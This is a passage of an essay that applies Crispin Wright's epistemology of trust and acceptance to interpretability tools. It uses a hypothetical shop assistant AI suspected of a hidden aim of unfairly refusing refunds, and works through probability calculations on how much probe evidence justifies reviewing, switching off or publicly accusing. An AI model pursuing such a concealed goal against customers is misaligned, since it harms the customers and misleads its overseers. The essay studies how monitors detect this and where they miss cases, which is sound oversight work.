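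Nobody can conduct an inquiry without perception or memory, but the manager of the shop can decline to say what his assistant intends. If he does judge the assistant's intentions, a mistake might lead him to keep a dishonest assistant or get rid of a good one. An optional method that can make matters worse does not qualify for Wright's kind of trust, even if nobody can prove it unreliable.

### Relying on an output without believing it

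Even if the manager shouldn't simply trust the method, he may still be able to use it. Wright imagines Robinson Crusoe starving on an island where the only food is an unfamiliar fruit. Crusoe has no evidence that the fruit is edible, but he should eat it, because he will die if he doesn't and poisoning would be no worse. Wright says Crusoe commits himself to acting on the assumption that the fruit is edible. This commitment serves one purpose and lasts only while he has nothing else to eat, and he can make it without believing the assumption.

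A person can act in a way that would benefit her if a claim were true without accepting the claim. For example, an airline passenger who takes free accident insurance gains from the policy only if there is an accident, but she does not accept that the plane will crash, or she would refuse to board. To accept a claim, in the sense Wright settles on, a person must be disposed to draw its consequences and, so far as she acts rationally, to act as someone who believed the claim would act.

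Wright also thinks that acceptance without trust cannot justify further beliefs. A person who doubts whether her eyes are working can say what she would believe about the weather if they were, but she can't rationally come to believe it just by looking. So if the researcher has adopted a doubtful label only as a working hypothesis, she shouldn't conclude from it that the assistant represents the customer as lying. Forgetting six months later that the label was a hypothesis wouldn't justify that conclusion either.

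She could also accept a method for some claims and not for others. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher Hacking discusses, holds that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is right about what we can observe. Similarly, the researcher could use an attribution graph to predict how the assistant's reply will change when she suppresses a feature, without taking a view on whether the model reasons by the steps in the graph. She would then need evidence only that the predictions come true, which is much easier to get than evidence about the steps.

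How much evidence she needs depends on what people will do with the result. Wright remarks in a footnote that the evidence required for a presupposition may well vary with the interests at stake, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Let p be the probability that the assistant aims to save money regardless of what customers deserve. Acting on this claim gains g if it is true and loses c if it is false, so acting is worthwhile on average when

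p × g > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose that 1 assistant in 100 has the aim, and that the researcher has several independent tests, each with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms. Every positive result multiplies the odds by 9. After one, the probability is about 8 per cent; after two, 45 per cent; after three, 88 per cent; and after four, 98.5 per cent. The manager is considering three actions, with invented costs:

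| Action | Loss if the claim is false | Gain if it is true | Probability needed | Positive results needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of old refusals | £30 | £900 | 3.2% | 1 |
| Switch the assistant off for a week | £5,000 | £5,000 | 50% | 3 |
| Publicly accuse the supplier of cheating | £500,000 | £10,000 | 98% | 4 |

One positive result is enough for him to start reading, even though his suspicion about the assistant is still very probably wrong. Accusing the supplier on the same evidence would be reckless. The last column assumes that the tests are independent, but three methods that all look for directions may provide hardly more evidence than one. He should therefore have a different kind of evidence before he switches the assistant off, such as a clear pattern in the requests it has refused.

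Using an output only as a lead is normal practice in medicine. Durán imagines a version of the BenevolentAI program that finds patterns in data without drawing on any medical theory, and that also proposes baricitinib. He says researchers should believe the proposal only once they have related it to what is known about Covid-19 and clinical trials have shown its worth. They could still have good reason to run the trials before they believe it.

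The manager might instead treat the output as one consideration among several, but he must then avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose he wants to know whether the customer really is lying, and considers both the courier's record and a high score from the lie probe. The model read the record as part of the conversation. If the score is high because of the record, it adds no further evidence that the customer is lying, even if the probe is perfectly accurate about the model.

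Someone who follows a method's leads also relies on the method when it flags nothing. Suppose the assistant has refused 1,000 refunds, 40 of them unfairly, and a probe flags 100 of the refusals for review, including 20 of the unfair ones. If the manager reads only those 100, he will find 20 unfair refusals and may think he has dealt with the problem. To estimate how many the probe missed, he could also read 90 of the other 900, chosen at random. He should expect about two of these to be unfair, which would suggest that roughly 20 of the 900 are. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they would be enough to show that he shouldn't assume an unflagged refusal was fair.
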